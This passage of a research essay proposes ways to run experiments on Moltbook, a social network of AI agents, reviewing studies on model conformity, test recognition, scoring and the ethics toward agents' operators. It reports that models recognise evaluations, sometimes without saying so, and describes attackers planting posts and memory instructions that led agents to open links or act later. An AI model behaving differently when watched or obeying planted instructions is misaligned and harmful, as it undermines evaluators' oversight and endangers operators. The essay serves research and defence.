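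Repetition can outweigh the number of speakers. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single wrong line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%. On a platform where one script can publish the same post hundreds of times, researchers studying the effect of many agents agreeing have to hold the amount of repeated text constant.

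### What frontier models yield to

Hu and Qu's models are far less capable than the best ones available. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill in the blank in ten sentences 100 times to learn which words it used on its own. They then had it choose between two words, first alone and again after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

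All six models conformed, but how much depended on the word. With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by an average of:

- 49 percentage points if the model also used the group's word by itself
- 30 points if it never used the word but the meaning was close to its favourite
- 24 points if the meaning was only partly similar
- 0 points if the meaning was very different

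For words that the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

These sentences have no single right answer, so a model can easily switch to a word it was almost as likely to choose. The experiment had no condition without speakers, so repetition of the word may explain part of the shift. Still, the result suggests that agents are easiest to influence towards things they might have written anyway. A researcher who plants an outlandish idea and finds no effect therefore can't conclude that agents ignore one another.

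### Whether agents favour their own kind

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told 12 open-weight models that they were AI assistants in a group study and showed them seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 17.4% of the time when the participants were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled as people. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%, not reliably different from the rate for people.

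A meaningless label had a larger effect than the AI label. Models assigned to a "blue" group adopted the wrong answer from blue participants 16.4% of the time and from green participants 4.2% of the time. The preference for AI peers may therefore have less to do with AI than with being told about two groups and assigned to one. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate at which they adopted the wrong answer without labels fell to 6.7%, and the AI label no longer had a significant effect.

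Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, seem to have found the opposite. On yes/no questions about a text, four models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time after nine human experts had given it, and 16.0% of the time after nine language models had. But friends had about the same influence as language models. When one friend and one language model disagreed, models that changed their answer sided with the language model 60 to 72% of the time, depending on the task.

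The two studies are compatible if a source's expertise influences models more than whether the source is human or AI, and models slightly favor AI sources when nobody is an expert. Neither study tested a current frontier model. Nearly every author on Moltbook is supposed to be an agent, so claims of expertise probably vary more there than human or AI status does, which makes them the more useful label to randomize.

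### Fitting in and being right

Psychologists distinguish between informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence, where they go along to be accepted or avoid conflict. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for normative influence using a question with no right answer. A model that preferred an apple had to vote on which fruit a group of 20 should display, after being told that other members preferred a banana.

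Four of six models switched to the banana more often when their vote would be public under their name than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to having its vote made public, but it switched much more often when the vote would also affect its later evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that responded to neither.

The other members' opinions were the same in every version, so the evidence they gave about the fruit can't explain the difference. However, a warning about evaluation may affect a model's answer by hinting at which one the researchers want. A platform company could run a more natural test by telling a random half of agents that others can see how they vote.

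*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), an experiment with nine leading models of the time, points more to informational influence. Each model got one clue of its own and the opinions of up to three advisers, all with a stated reliability, so the researchers could calculate how much weight each deserved. When the information was 67% or 70% reliable, the models gave too little weight to both their own clue and the advisers. At 55%, they gave the advisers more than 1.5 times the deserved weight and their own clue about 0.8 times.

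The paper likens this last result to social pressure. But a model that gives every expert the same weight would also give too much weight to one who is barely better than a coin toss. Only the legal task used the 55% figure, so something about legal cases may have caused the difference.

### Misleading and correcting

If wrong majorities mislead agents more than right ones correct them, errors will tend to accumulate on a platform. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, conclude that this is so, but other results don't clearly support it:

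| Study | Open-weight models | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 4 | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, named peers | 6 | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, general knowledge | 23 | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, obscure facts | 23 | 82.2% | 94.3% |

Qu and colleagues base their conclusion on increases compared with a group of six peers who gave mixed answers. When all the peers were wrong, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose by 47.3 percentage points. When all the peers were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by only 18.8 points. But in the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. This group was therefore already leading some models to correct wrong answers and helping others keep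 right ones.

Hu and Qu used the same questions, but their baseline was a request to double-check. Compared with that baseline, named peers raised the two rates by almost the same amount, 56.5 and 55.8 points. Models tend to get harder questions wrong, so neither comparison is entirely fair.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found that models yield to the group most where they can't check an answer. Instructions to resist the group also made models reject its correct answers. With the strongest instruction, models kept 7.9 points more of their own correct answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Both rates improved when models reasoned first, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer.

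A researcher who plants only false claims can't distinguish a gullible agent from one that responds sensibly to what it reads. Also planting some true claims that agents often get wrong would help separate the two.

### Errors in scoring

A person or a program has to label the agents' posts, and labelling errors can hide a real effect or create a false one. Before their experiment with ranked feeds, Usman and Williamson ran 80 exploratory trials, some of which tested ways to stop misinformation from spreading. They tried three ways to detect misinformation in the agents' posts, and all three failed.

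A search for posts containing every keyword found none, although some posts closely restated the false claim. A measure of similarity in meaning found such posts but couldn't distinguish endorsements of the claim from rebuttals. Two language models acting as judges assigned the same label only 43.6% of the time, and their labels implied different directions for the treatment's effect.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

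*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Usman and Williamson report a kappa of 0.258, which implies an expected agreement of about 24%, since (0.436 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.258. Hussain and Nielbo report 0.96 for a rater who sorted 57 school and university subjects by whether a model can work out the answers. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two judges with the same base model may make the same mistakes.

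Usman and Williamson recommend human labels or a measure that has been tested on telling agreement from disagreement. For example, people who don't know which group a post came from could label several hundred posts as endorsing, rejecting or only mentioning the idea. The researcher could then check an automatic judge against those labels and finalize the scoring method before comparing the groups.

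The human labels can also be used to correct for the judge's errors. If the judge correctly flags 80% of the posts that endorse the idea and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a true difference of 6 percentage points will be measured as 6 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 4.2 points. Dividing 4.2 by 0.7 recovers the true difference.

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Suppose 10% of agents in each group write about their mistakes, so the planted post had no effect on how many do. If the judge is a keyword search and the keywords come from that post, it might find 90% of these agents in the treatment group, which copied the post's wording, but only 50% in the control group. The researcher would then measure 9% and 5%, and wrongly conclude that the post had spread the idea, although it had only spread its wording.

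### Replies that a person wrote

On a live platform, a reply that the researcher attributes to an agent may have been written by the person who operates it. The intervals between posts don't reliably show which of them wrote it. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate of the effect on accounts, but that effect can include the operator's response as well as the agent's. If a post raises the outcome by 5 points in the 80% of accounts that agents run alone and by 15 points in the 20% where people write the replies, the average effect is 7 points. A researcher who attributed the whole effect to agents would overstate their response by 2 points.

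The platform company could reduce the problem by counting only replies that arrive within a minute of the request that delivered the post. Few people would read a post and answer it that quickly, though an operator could still tell the agent in advance what to write. A more reliable method is to recruit operators who agree to record the prompt that starts each session, but these volunteers may not be typical. Researchers can also place their own agents on the platform and randomize what those agents read. They would then know that a model wrote every reply, but the result would apply only to agents with similar instructions.

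### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of the three large companies did best in its family.

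In a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The two sets of records differ, so these figures don't show a trend. The models in *EvalDetectBench*, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also older than today's best.

Models may be less likely to notice a test when nobody asks whether they are in one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 15 models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 2.7% of cases when a hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a tool. The rate can be far higher in safety tests of frontier models. Forkast reports that the testing group Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Even that figure may be too low, because a model can recognize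 a test without saying so, as Anthropic reports of its model Mythos 5.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but evaluators take the risk seriously. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

These findings matter for blinding, which means keeping subjects from knowing which experimental group they are in. If agents in both groups are equally suspicious, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to agents that suspect nothing. If the treatment looks artificial, suspicion will be more common in the treatment group and could produce a difference by itself. If 2.7% of the agents in that group are suspicious, their suspicion could change the group's result by at most 2.7 percentage points.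 If 41% are, it could account for most of the effects in this section.

Researchers should report signs of suspicion separately for each group. Dropping the suspicious agents isn't safe, because the treatment may have influenced which agents became suspicious.

An experiment is harder for agents to recognize on a live platform, where an added post appears among thousands of ordinary ones, than in a prompt listing seven identical wrong answers, which resembles a famous psychology experiment. But the planted posts have to look ordinary too. In *EvalDetectBench*, records of real use seemed more or less test-like depending on which model had produced them, so the same model should write the treatment and control posts. Before the experiment, the researcher could mix planted posts with real ones and ask several models to pick out the planted ones. An AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level,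 would suggest that agents won't notice them either. Agents that search the web could also find a public preregistration, so the researcher should keep it sealed until the experiment ends.

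## Who is able to run such an experiment

Moltbook's owner could run almost any of the experiments described so far. Outsiders can run some of them too, by one of three other routes:

| Route | What the researcher can change | What the researcher can log | Whose permission it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform company | Feeds, votes, limits and instruction files for any agent | Every request, including which posts each agent downloaded | The company's |
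| Ordinary accounts | Only what those accounts post, comment on and vote for | Public posts and comments, and the researcher's own agents | Nobody's in advance, but the site's terms apply |
| Filter with recruited operators | What the recruited agents receive | Everything that passes between those agents and the site | The operators', and the site's terms apply |
| Open platform | Feeds, moderation labels and apps for users who choose them | All public activity, and what the researcher's own feed or app displayed | The participants', within the platform's rules |

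Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, rated seven kinds of experiment on human social media as low, medium or high on nine properties, such as realism, control and independence from the platform company. Experiments run by the company scored high on realism, control and scale but low on independence. Experiments with ordinary accounts were just as realistic but gave researchers little control. Surveys, mock platforms and simulations offered plenty of control but less realism, and browser extensions fell in between. Only experiments on open platforms combined high realism with at least medium scores for control, independence, reproducibility and compliance with laws and ethical standards. They scored low on ease of use and on keeping treatment and control groups apart.

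The five researchers assigned the scores themselves, so the scores are only a rough guide. Some scores would also change if the users were agents. A simulated user only stands in for a person, while agents on a private copy of Moltbook can run the same software and models as those on the real site. A browser extension misses whatever a person reads on a phone, but an agent usually gets everything from Moltbook through one interface, where a researcher can intercept it.

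### The platform company

Companies sometimes let academics help design experiments, as Meta did for the studies of the 2020 US election. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that such partnerships are rare and selective, and that the company's own staff still make every change. Since buying Moltbook, Meta doesn't appear to have announced any research access to the site or any testing of agents there.

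Meta may well run such experiments for its own purposes. In *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, Sobhan (2026) quotes the company as saying that the purchase "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Meta therefore has good reason to test how agents respond to one another, but it has no obligation to publish the results.

Researchers also can't count on the site staying open. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports that Meta let existing users continue after the purchase but indicated that the arrangement might be temporary. Moltbook was still running in October, but an experiment that needs five months of alternating weeks is risky there.

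European law gives outside researchers access to some platform data but no right to run experiments. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. It covers services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook and Instagram are designated, but the Commission designates each service separately, so Meta's ownership of Moltbook doesn't bring it under the rule. With about 12,000 active agents a week, Moltbook is very probably too small, even if people who only read it count as users.

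A network of billions of agents, like the one Zuckerberg has described, could easily pass the threshold. Vetted researchers could then ask for records of which posts the server sent to which agents, but they couldn't make the company randomize anything.

### Ordinary accounts on Moltbook

Anyone who registers an agent can post, comment and vote, so an outsider can run many of the seeding experiments. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson and colleagues ran all 13 of their agents from one rented server and collected the agents' posts and comments through Moltbook's API. An outsider can't hide a post, change the feed or edit the platform's instructions.

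Rate limits slow the work but don't prevent it. Moltbook's skill.md limits each agent to 50 comments a day, or 20 in its first 24 hours. Within those limits, five new agents could place a supportive comment under 3,000 posts and a neutral one under 3,000 others in 25 days.

The verification puzzle is a bigger nuisance. The rules that Wilson and colleagues reproduce give an agent five minutes to solve a maths word problem, and Moltbook suspends the agent after ten failures. An agent that posts 20 times a day and fails one puzzle in 20 would be suspended in ten days, unless the count resets.

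A post stays invisible until its author solves the puzzle, so a researcher who doesn't check could conclude that agents ignored a planted post that none of them could see. A researcher can avoid this mistake by looking for each post from a second account and replacing any that don't appear. Replacing them shouldn't bias the comparison if the same agents publish the treatment and control posts, because the puzzle then doesn't depend on which kind of post it is.

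Outsiders also have no record of what each agent downloaded. If a planted post gets no response, they can't tell whether agents read it or never received it. Ordinary accounts are therefore best for randomizing posts or threads and counting public responses. They are poorly suited to measuring how reading a post affects an agent that never replies to it.

A researcher who runs agents also answers for what those agents publish. DigitalToday reports that Moltbook's earlier terms placed responsibility for an agent's posts on the AI itself, and that the terms introduced after Meta's purchase stress the human operator's responsibility. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that a site's terms can also restrict bots, automated data collection or manipulation of content even where the law allows them. A site built for agents can hardly ban all automation, but its owner could treat coordinated votes from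 several research accounts as manipulation and suspend the accounts halfway through the experiment, so it is safer to check the current terms and ask the owner first.

### A filter between the agent and the site

Outer Limits, a browser extension by Mao and colleagues, lets researchers change what participants see on Reddit without Reddit's help. The researcher uses two spreadsheets to list the posts and comments to display. When a participant opens one of the chosen pages, the extension looks up that person's experimental group and replaces the post's title, text, image, author, date, score and comments. The rest of the page still comes from Reddit.

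If the participant votes on the altered post, the extension catches the click before Reddit's code can react, changes the displayed score and sends a record to the researchers. It handles comments similarly. The participant seems to be using Reddit as usual, but nobody else on Reddit sees the altered post or the participant's votes and comments on it.

To check whether the altered pages looked real, Mao and colleagues showed 219 people either two authentic posts or two altered ones. They found no significant difference in how unusual the pages seemed, and further tests ruled out differences of half a standard deviation or more. That margin is wide, and they had not fixed it in advance. One of the two authentic posts was also a poor benchmark because its author had deleted the title and text, so the altered post didn't have to look very natural to match it.

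A similar filter for agents could run on the operator's own machine, so that the agent's key never leaves it. The following design is a proposal:

1. An operator agrees to take part, installs the filter and points the agent's Moltbook requests at it.
2. The agent asks for the newest fifteen posts, and the filter passes the request to Moltbook.
3. The filter checks each post that comes back against the agent's assignment. It removes the posts that the agent should not see and fills the gaps with the next ones in the feed, so that the agent still gets fifteen.
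4. The filter records what Moltbook sent and what the agent received.
5. The agent writes its posts and comments, and the filter records them and sends them on to Moltbook.

This works well for hiding real posts. Adding invented ones is harder, because Moltbook would reject a reply to a post that doesn't exist on its server. The filter would have to accept the reply in Moltbook's place, as Outer Limits does, and show it again whenever the agent returned to the thread. The agent might also mention the invented post in a real post, and other agents would then discuss something they couldn't find. For an experiment with invented posts, it is therefore better to keep everything the agent writes from reaching Moltbook. The researcher can then measure the agent's own response, but not whether it influences other agents.

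The filter would give researchers a record of what each agent was exposed to, which ordinary accounts lack. It would also let them ask operators which instructions and base model each agent uses. The main difficulty would probably be finding enough operators. With 200 agents split evenly between treatment and control, and 10% of the control group writing about a theme, the smallest difference a researcher could reliably detect is about 12 percentage points.

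A researcher could detect smaller differences by using each agent several times. They could pick ten unrelated themes and, separately for each agent, hide the posts about a random half of them. This gives 2,000 combinations of agent and theme and lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 4 points. The calculation assumes that an agent's responses to different themes are independent. Agents that write about everything they read would violate this assumption, but comparing hidden and visible themes within the same agent removes much of the problem.

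Interference between recruited agents would be rare with 200 participants among 12,000 active agents, and the filter could also remove posts by other participants.

### Building on an open platform

Outsiders don't need a workaround on social networks that let them replace parts of the system. The largest example that Condom-Tibau and colleagues discuss is Bluesky, a site for short posts that resembles X. Anyone can build an app for reading Bluesky, a feed that selects and orders posts, or a labeler that attaches warnings to posts. Users choose which of these to use and keep their accounts and contacts when they switch. Researchers can follow all new public activity on the network through a public stream called the Firehose.

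Condom-Tibau and colleagues designed, but did not run, an experiment to test whether warning labels on misinformation make people less likely to share it.

The researchers first choose the groups, the outcomes, the sample size and the length of the study. They check the plan against Bluesky's rules and the law, obtain ethical approval and preregister the study. They then build a labeler that reads the Firehose and marks posts it identifies as misinformation, and a modified copy of Bluesky's own app that shows those labels only to the treatment group. The modified app also records which posts appear on the screen, how long people look at them and what they try to share.

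Changing the labels is a small part of the programming. The researchers also have to remove Bluesky's name and logo from the app, write their own privacy information, and replace the services that would send crash reports and usage data to Bluesky. They have to keep everything running until the study ends.

Next they recruit participants, who read about the study, consent, fill in a questionnaire and install the app. Recruiting through advertisements or a paid survey service is faster than waiting for Bluesky's users to find the app, but many people recruited this way may never have used Bluesky. During the experiment, the researchers combine the app's records with public data on posts, likes and follows. Afterwards they compare the groups, tell participants what the study was about, and publish the code. They can then shut the app down or leave it available for other studies.

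Two of the safeguards would greatly affect a study of influence. When a participant shares misinformation, the app only pretends to share it, and it hides participants' new posts from everyone outside the study. This protects people who never agreed to take part, but the experiment can't follow an idea from a participant to the wider network. Participants also get no replies from outsiders, which could change how they behave. Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge that such protection has to be weighed against realism.

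The same approach could work for agents, since a program can use Bluesky as easily as a person can. A researcher could build a feed that serves different posts to two random halves of a group of agents, and log which posts each agent received. But most of Bluesky's users are people, and they would see the agents' posts unless the researcher withheld them. A separate agent platform built on Bluesky's open software would avoid this problem and let operators choose which experimental feeds their agents use. But the platform would have to attract enough operators, and Moltbook's decline in activity suggests that keeping them would be difficult.

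### A village whose operators are known

Researchers can also run an experiment in a place where agents' operators are already gathered. Edge Esmeralda is a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where several hundred people lived for up to four weeks in June 2026. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a trial there with 239 agents. The organisers supplied most of them, using an open-source program called Hermes, and some residents connected agents they already had. Each agent could read the village calendar, sign its operator up for events and negotiate introductions with other agents.

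Residents sent these agents 4,866 messages, or about 20 per agent. A matching service identified 9,688 possible connections between residents and suggested 572 of them, and 147 of those pairs began chatting. One resident built a forum similar to Moltbook, where agents published 469 posts and worked on a constitution for the village. In a separate project, 82 AI personas divided $10,000 of community money among residents' proposals.

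The organisers checked each resident's identity before setting up an agent, which for an experimenter is the great advantage over Moltbook. They could ask residents for consent, find out what instructions residents had given their agents, and ask afterwards whether a person or an agent had written a particular post. They also managed access to the base models centrally, so they could have randomly assigned half the agents a different model or different instructions.

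The published results don't include such a comparison. Cosmos Institute calls the trial an initial field test and mostly reports counts. In a plan published beforehand, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised preregistered hypotheses, surveys at the start and end, and logs of agents' messages to one another. One prediction was that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. Such a difference would be weak evidence that the agents helped, because outgoing people probably use their agents more and would meet more people anyway. The matching service could have tested its effect by suggesting only a random half of equally promising connections and comparing how many pairs in each half met.

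To study influence between agents, the organisers could have shown selected forum posts to only half the agents. With 239 agents, if 10% normally showed the behaviour being measured, they could reliably have detected a difference of about 11 percentage points. But the operators ate together and talked about what their agents were doing, so an idea could easily have passed from a treated agent to a control agent through their operators.

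The agents also drew on a shared supply of credits for running their models, and sometimes used it up. If a treatment makes agents more active, the control group may have fewer credits left and do less. The difference between the groups would then overstate the effect. Giving each agent its own budget would prevent this.

### What running the agents costs

The village's agents processed 17.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or about 73 million per agent. Edge Esmeralda had sought $60,000 to $90,000 for computing, which would cover that many tokens at an average price of roughly $3.40 to $5.10 per million. But the organisers drew up this budget for more than 500 attendees, so it doesn't show what they spent.

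For agents on Moltbook, the cost depends mostly on how often they visit and how much text they carry with them. Suppose an agent calls its model ten times per visit, and each call includes 20,000 tokens of instructions, posts and earlier conversation. A visit then uses 200,000 tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the costs would be:

| Experiment | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
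| 13 agents with 400 visits each | 1.04 billion | $1,040 |
| 1,000 agents for two weeks, visiting every four hours | 16.8 billion | $16,800 |
| 1,000 agents for two weeks, visiting every half hour | 134.4 billion | $134,400 |

A model that costs five times as much per token multiplies every figure by five. Long memories can raise the cost even more. Wilson and colleagues let their agents keep one continuing session, which could hold up to 200,000 tokens for most of the models. If each call carried 150,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the smallest experiment in the table would cost $7,800. Discounts for repeated text would lower that somewhat.

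Recruiting operators may well be cheaper than running agents directly, because operators already pay for their own models. Running 200 agents every half hour for two weeks would cost the researcher about $26,900 under the same assumptions. Paying 200 operators $50 each to install a filter would cost $10,000, though the researcher would also have to build the filter. The recruited agents would also have the varied instructions and memories of agents that people actually use.

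## What is owed to the people behind the agents

Operators who install a filter on their own machines know they are part of an experiment, but most other experiments on Moltbook would affect operators who don't know about them. A researcher's post could lead these operators' agents to run up costs, reveal private information or give the operators bad advice.

### Whether operators are research subjects

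In the United States, the Common Rule sets the main ethical requirements for federally funded research on people. The health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" either obtains information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" or uses "identifiable private information". Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes.

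An agent isn't a living individual, so it can't be a human subject. Its operator is a human subject only if the researcher obtains information about the operator. A researcher can therefore cause an operator real trouble without making that person a human subject.

Suppose a researcher upvotes an agent's post and counts the posts the agent writes afterwards. If the agent acts without its operator's involvement, the data are about software, and the operator probably isn't a research subject. But if the operator notices the upvote and tells the agent to write more of the same, the researcher has changed a person's environment and recorded that person's response.

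The researcher usually can't tell which of these happened. *Agents in the Wild* found that activity in Moltbook's first nine days peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as a sign that people ran most agents interactively. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* shows posts spread almost evenly around the clock over 78 days, perhaps because scripts wrote so many of them. Some data from an upvote experiment are probably about people, so an ethics board should decide whether the operators are subjects.

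A post that changes an agent's advice can affect the operator more directly, because many agents also work as personal assistants or coding agents. Suppose a planted post claims that weekly backups are unnecessary, and an agent repeats this to its operator. If the researcher records only what agents write on Moltbook, the study may gather no information about operators, so on a strict reading they aren't subjects, even though they could lose their files. They clearly become subjects if the researcher asks them whether they followed the advice.

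The case for protecting an agent's operator is strongest when a post makes the agent run a task. When Zenity's posts led agents to open a link, the company logged the internet addresses of the machines and plotted them on a map. An address alone may not make the operator readily identifiable, which is the Common Rule's test. But if the task returns file names or calendar entries, the researcher has obtained private information that may well identify someone. Running a task on a person's computer without permission may also break computer-misuse laws, even if an ethics board approves the study.

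Even when operators are subjects, a review board can waive the consent requirement if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. HHS defines minimal risk by comparison with the harm and discomfort of ordinary daily life. Daily life on Moltbook would be a poor standard. *Agents in the Wild* flagged 15,915 attacks there in nine days, and a researcher who treated that as normal could justify adding almost any hostile post.

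### Data about agents can identify people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies a different test. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if the information is already public and the researcher changed nothing. An IP address can count if the researcher has a realistic way to link it to someone. An upvote experiment that isn't human-subjects research in the United States may therefore still involve personal data in Europe. The researcher then needs a legal basis for using the data and usually has to inform the people concerned, although there are exceptions for research.

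Researchers who study Moltbook can easily overlook that an agent's profile can lead directly to a person, even if the agent's name is a pseudonym. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that agent identifiers "do not correspond to human individuals", yet they also analysed the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* concludes that its data collection involved no human subjects and needed no approval from an ethics board. It acknowledges that operators may not have expected or agreed to the archiving of their agents' posts. It also withholds the list of which agents follow which, because the list could reveal groups of agents with the same operator. But its published columns include the owner's X handle, which would identify an operator much more directly.

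### How an experiment could harm operators

The simplest harm to an agent's operator is a larger bill. At $0.20 a visit, as in the earlier example, an agent that visits every half hour costs about $134 over two weeks. A planted post that doubles the agent's work at each visit would add about another $134.

An experiment could also lead agents to reveal private information. *Agents in the Wild* reports 25,376 "potential security issues" in nine days, all of them matches from an automated scan. Its project page less accurately calls them sensitive items that agents leaked. They include 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents, which aren't leaks, and 6,128 references to agents' instructions. One agent accounts for 8,118 of the matches. Only 572 look like API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service, and some of those may be made-up examples. But a single working key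 could let a stranger run up charges on the operator's account.

Even the invented post that urges agents to keep a public log of their mistakes carries this risk. An agent that handles its operator's email might disclose that it sent a salary figure to the wrong person. The invented post would be safer if it called only for a log of mistakes made on Moltbook, such as posting in the wrong community.

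Agents can also change things on the operator's computer. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) points out that OpenClaw can have access to email, files, calendars and financial accounts. Some attackers on Moltbook planted instructions in agents' memories to take effect later. A researcher wouldn't do this on purpose, but an agent may save an experimental post to its memory without being told to, and act on it after the researcher has deleted the original.

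An agent's posts can also damage its operator's reputation. If a planted argument draws an agent into a hostile exchange, the insults appear under a name that readers may be able to trace to the operator. An agent that repeats itself can also lose access to the site. Zenity Labs reports that Moltbook suspended an account for 24 hours the first time it reposted a text and for a week after further attempts.

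Bad advice is probably the hardest harm to detect, because the agent gives it in a private conversation. If 1,000 agents read a false claim and 2% repeat it to their operators, 20 operators get wrong information. The researcher doesn't know which 20, so any correction has to reach all 1,000.

It is unclear who would have to compensate an operator. MacCleery thinks that under current US law probably no one would be liable if an attack made an agent send money to a stranger. That may be too pessimistic for an experiment, where the operator can identify who wrote the post and show that it was deliberate.

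### Consent and the Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over online experiments is about a study in which Facebook withheld emotional posts from some users' feeds. Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

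Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment objected that users had agreed only to the standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. The measured effects were tiny, so a study with small effects can still provoke a dispute over consent.

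Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that it was appropriate for the journal to publish the paper, but warned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. Meta could likewise act legally with Moltbook but anger operators who never knowingly agreed to take part.

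Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, defends running some experiments without consent. Suppose an employer wants staff to save more for retirement and considers telling them how much colleagues of the same age save. The employer could tell everyone, or no one, without asking for their consent. Meyer argues that it is no worse to tell a random half and find out whether it helps, and calls the tendency to object only to the experiment the A/B illusion.

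The Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues in which many people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a leader imposing an untested policy on everyone raised the issue.

The argument applies well to experiments with Moltbook's instruction files. The platform company edited them six times in forty days, apparently without asking operators. Giving each new version to a random half of agents would have imposed no more on operators than giving it to all of them, and would have shown what the edits did.

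This defence fits experiments by outsiders less well. Meyer limits it to low-risk tests of a practice on the people it affects, who must also stand to benefit from the results. An outsider who plants posts to study influence usually falls outside that limit, because nobody would otherwise have imposed those posts on operators, and the operators may gain nothing from the answer. Meyer also requires that the researcher avoid asking for consent because asking would distort the results, and not merely for convenience.

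The law professor Ryan Calo objected that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their users. Meyer replied that the defence excludes such tests. Meyer also wants people with no stake in a study to review it beforehand and researchers to tell subjects about it afterwards, and believes the Facebook team should have arranged both.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

A more recent dispute involved AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that researchers from the University of Zurich posted such comments for several months without disclosing that an AI had written them. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers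 argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying such advice isn't legally binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning. The university at first called the risks minimal and declined to block publication, but the researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The committee now plans to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

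Even afterwards, it was unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers themselves were responsible for the project. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about possible profiling of Reddit users, first had to work out whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Before running an experiment on an agent platform, researchers should agree in writing who will answer complaints and pay for any damage.

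Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were debating with people. This objection is weaker on Moltbook, where readers expect AI authors. But operators could still lose trust in the site if research accounts invent experiences or cast votes that only look independent.

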